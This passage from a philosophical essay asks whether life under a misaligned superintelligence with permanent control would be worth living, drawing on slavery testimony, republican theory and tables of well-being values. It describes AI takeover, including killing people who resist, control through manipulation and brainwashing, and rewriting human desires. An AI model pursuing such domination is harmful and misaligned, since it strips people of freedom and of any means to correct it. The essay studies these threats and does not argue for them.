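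Republicans usually respond to domination by reforming institutions, for example by putting the master under a law he cannot change. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that this remedy would fail against a superintelligence, because the domination would come from the gap in ability, not from badly designed institutions. A legal right to override the AI would be useless if nobody could exercise it. The paper adds that Pettit assumed rulers and ruled to be roughly equal in intelligence, so it is unclear what it would mean to contest a superintelligence's decisions. As a partial remedy, Bales mentions that AI systems that cared about people might set up institutions to restrain those that did not. People would then be safer from any single AI, but still at the mercy of all of them together.

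In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) replies that Sparrow's argument would also count against God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could overthrow him or look him in the eye as an equal. Anyone convinced by Sparrow should therefore hope that God does not exist, even a perfectly good God who has never interfered. Luck thinks that people who find this hard to accept should give up the idea that more freedom is always better.

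Luck supports this with a story about future humans who, corrupted by luxury, plan to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten them. A superintelligence that could never act against human interests would have to let them do it, whereas one that could stop them would dominate them. Luck thinks the future with the dominating superintelligence is better. He says people should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as they can be under a power that would interfere only when it was right to. Parents have a similar power over their children, and few people think it should be abolished.

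Luck does not say that a friendly superintelligence would be good, and he is not confident that it would be the right kind of ruler. His defence applies even less well to a misaligned superintelligence, because its goals are not the ones its makers intended and it might interfere for reasons unrelated to right and wrong. The rebels at Masada, as Josephus presents them, drew a similar distinction when they resolved to serve only God. It is therefore reasonable to grant that people under a misaligned superintelligence would live in subjugation, however comfortable they were.

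Some people like the idea of being kept as pets anyway. Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, as saying that people want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". A more modest argument is that a happy pet is better off than a dead person, even if nobody wants to be a pet. Once a superintelligence has permanent control, people can no longer choose independence, and many people who already rely on others for nearly everything are glad to be alive. Luck compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane that will, at best, be hijacked and land safely after a few traumatic days. Nobody should board that plane, but a passenger already in the air should hope for a hijacking rather than a crash.

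The argument is sound if the pet really is happy, but real pets are a poor guide to whether a person kept as one would be. Kind owners neuter their pets, give away their young and have them put down. A person would know that their owner could do these things, which a dog does not. Fountain Hughes, who had been enslaved, said he would rather die than be a slave again because a slave is "nothing but a dog".

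### What would carry over from slavery

Slaveholders wanted people's labour, but a superintelligence probably would not. Van Belle points out that robots would do physical work more cheaply and reliably, and that a superintelligence would have no use for forced human thinking. According to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of what people take from them, and conquered peoples have suffered in a similar way. A ruler with nothing to take from people would lack this common reason to make them suffer.

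But being useful also protected people, since a master who killed a slave lost the slave's labour. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud says that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Grace (2026) treats mass unemployment and human extinction as basically one issue in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, which makes sense if people are safe largely because they are useful. Garnet's general strike would also be useless, since a superintelligence would lose nothing if all humans stopped working.

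Violence need not carry over either. Masters whipped people to make them work and to stop them rebelling, and a superintelligence in full control would not need violence for either purpose. It might kill many people who could resist it while it was still taking over, but afterwards it would have gentler methods of control, such as the happy pills, manipulation and brainwashing that Van Belle mentions. Whether people could live without violence would still depend on the AI's goals. A misaligned AI could have almost any goals, and some might involve treating people horribly, for example as subjects of endless experiments.

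Contempt would probably be weaker than under slavery. Patterson's "social death" came largely from other people, who treated slaves as having no standing of their own. If everyone were subject to the AI, there would be no free people to look down on them. Neighbours could still honour each other, keep promises and recognise each other's marriages. They could pass Pettit's eyeball test with one another, though not with the AI. The zookeeper that keeps only some people alive would be worse, because those people might compete for its favour.

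Nobody would be buying children, so families would be safe from sale, but they could still face other kinds of interference. An AI that gave humanity a fixed share of resources might limit births, and one that kept a small population for its own purposes might choose who had children with whom. Jacobs's children could at least count on their mother to try to free them, but parents under a superintelligence could not outwit it.

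Life under a superintelligence could be worse than slavery in one respect, because there might be no hope of release. Enslaved Americans could sometimes escape to free states, and armies and legislatures eventually freed the rest. A superintelligence that controlled the whole world would leave nowhere to run, would not grow old, and might have no rival. Hook feared something similar from a Communist world government, but that government would still have needed human soldiers and officials, who could change sides. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes people who remain "numerous and materially prosperous" but have permanently lost their influence over civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it.

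People under a misaligned superintelligence might or might not be able to escape by dying, as Seneca thought a captive always could. An AI that did not care about individuals would have no reason to keep them alive. One that wanted to preserve humanity might have a reason, and it could watch people far more closely than any slave-ship crew could. In either case, being willing to die would not give people the power over their ruler that Seneca thought it gave a captive.

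### One comfortable life

A hypothetical teacher is forty when a misaligned superintelligence takes over, and he has forty years left to live. He keeps his home, his family, his friends and his health. The AI teaches better than he does, so he gives up his job and spends his days reading, travelling and playing chess. It never gives him an order, and he does not worry that it will. But it could overrule any choice he makes, and nobody will ever be able to stop it.

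A Stoic following the rule Cicero reports would tell the teacher to live, because nearly everything in the teacher's life accords with nature and the AI doesn't ask him to do anything shameful. If the teacher began to flatter the AI, as Sparrow expects people to, that would be a vice, but he could stop.

Republicans would call the teacher a slave, but Pettit's theory does not compare slavery with death. Cicero's remark that a longer slavery is worse holds only if each year has negative value, which does not seem true of the teacher's years. Addison's Cato might refuse on principle to live at the AI's mercy, though he advised his own son to live quietly under Caesar.

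Douglass said that he would prefer death to hopeless bondage, and the teacher's bondage is hopeless. Of all the testimony from formerly enslaved people, this is the hardest to reconcile with the teacher staying alive. But Douglass's bondage included whippings, forced work and the threat of sale, and he did not say what he would have chosen without them. Jacobs tells of a contented family whose new owner sold their sons, which shows that comfortable subjugation may not last. The only reason this does not apply to the teacher is that his comfort is stipulated to be permanent.

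The defenders of submission would mostly tell the teacher to live, though some of their arguments no longer work. Russell's main reason was that tyrannies end, but this one does not. Hobbes's defeated man is spared in return for promising to obey, but a superintelligence has little to gain from such a promise. Grotius's argument that life is the foundation of every other blessing is stronger here, because the teacher has kept most of the others. Kant would forbid him to kill himself, and honour gives him no reason to die, because the AI does not want his cooperation.

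We can compare the theories of well-being using the same figures as for the woman in the test case. Over forty years, the teacher's pleasures are worth 40 and all his goods together are worth 80. If he calmly dislikes being ruled, a desire theorist counts that as −10. Subjugation counts for −20 if it is a robust bad, and the damage to his life story counts for −50. The last two columns each change one feature.

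| Theory | The teacher | Someone born under the AI who does not mind it | The teacher, if the AI makes him content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 40 | 40 | 40 or more |
| Desire theory (aversion view) | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Objective list, with subjugation as a privation | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Objective list, with subjugation as a robust bad | 60 | 60 | 60 or less |
| Freedom as a condition of every other good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
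| Whole-life view | 30 | 80 | 30 or less |

Only the theory that makes freedom a condition of every other good implies that the teacher's life is not worth living, and even on that theory its value is zero, not negative. The AI might also reduce the value of what he does, since his achievements may seem pointless if it can discover and make everything better than people can. But people still enjoy chess even though computers have long beaten the best players, and losing achievement would only take away a good, which could not bring the value of his life below zero.

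### Changing one feature at a time

The possibility of release would give the teacher another reason to live, but he already has enough. It would matter more to someone whose life under the AI was slightly worse than death. In the earlier example of the argument from hope, each of a captive's subjugated years was worth −0.25, and each free year would have been worth 2.5. If the chance of release is one in a thousand each year and the captive has forty years left, living on is worth about −8, so the chance is too small to make that better than death. But a superintelligence might be able to keep people alive for a very long time. With a thousand years left, the captive has about a 63% chance of release, and living on is worth about 760.

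The same long life would be much worse if release were impossible. A thousand years at −0.25 come to −250, compared with −10 for forty years. It therefore matters a great deal whether the AI's control is permanent or only looks permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a low estimated chance of recovery does not show that recovery is impossible, and neither does a long wait. But the chance of release may not stay at one in a thousand. If the AI grows stronger every year, almost all the chance of release may fall in the first few decades.

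Blocking the teacher's exit would make no difference to the value of the life he is going to have, because he has no reason to leave it. It would matter if the AI might turn cruel. Suppose there is a chance *q* that it will, and that cruelty would make the rest of his life worth −1,000. If he could leave as soon as the cruelty began, living on would be worth about 80(1 − *q*), which is positive unless cruelty is certain. If he could not leave, it would be worth:

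80(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*

This is positive only if *q* is below about 7.4%. Eleazar reasoned this way when he urged his followers to die before the Romans captured them. It is a very poor argument for anyone frightened of AI today. No superintelligence rules the world, and people can still prevent one from doing so. Nobody knows whether *q* would be 1% or 20%, and a death based on a wrong forecast is irreversible.

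Whether someone was born under the AI matters mainly on the whole-life view, as the table shows. Under a permanent ruler, everyone alive would eventually have been born under it, so the argument that subjugation spoils a life story could apply to the first generation but not to the many that might follow. Those later generations might have lost more than they knew, since nobody alive would remember deciding anything important.

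The hardest case is an AI that changes what people want. If it removes the teacher's dislike of being ruled, a desire theorist will say his life has improved, and a hedonist will agree if the teacher also enjoys himself more. Garnet would call this change the highest crime. An objective list theorist can say that the teacher has lost something, especially if the AI deceived him, because he would then have lost knowledge too. On the whole-life view, his new contentment might make the story of his life worse.

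A small change of this kind would leave the teacher with a life worth living on most theories. If the AI replaced his memories, attachments and character, it might effectively kill him and leave someone else living contentedly in his house. A change between these extremes, like the injury to Nagel's contented patient, would be a severe misfortune but not clearly worse than death.

An AI with this power would also undermine the best evidence about life under its rule. A visitor could normally learn a lot by asking the teacher whether he was glad to be alive. If the AI could make anyone sincerely say yes, his answer would still show that he was content, but not whether he would have accepted such a life with the mind he had before.
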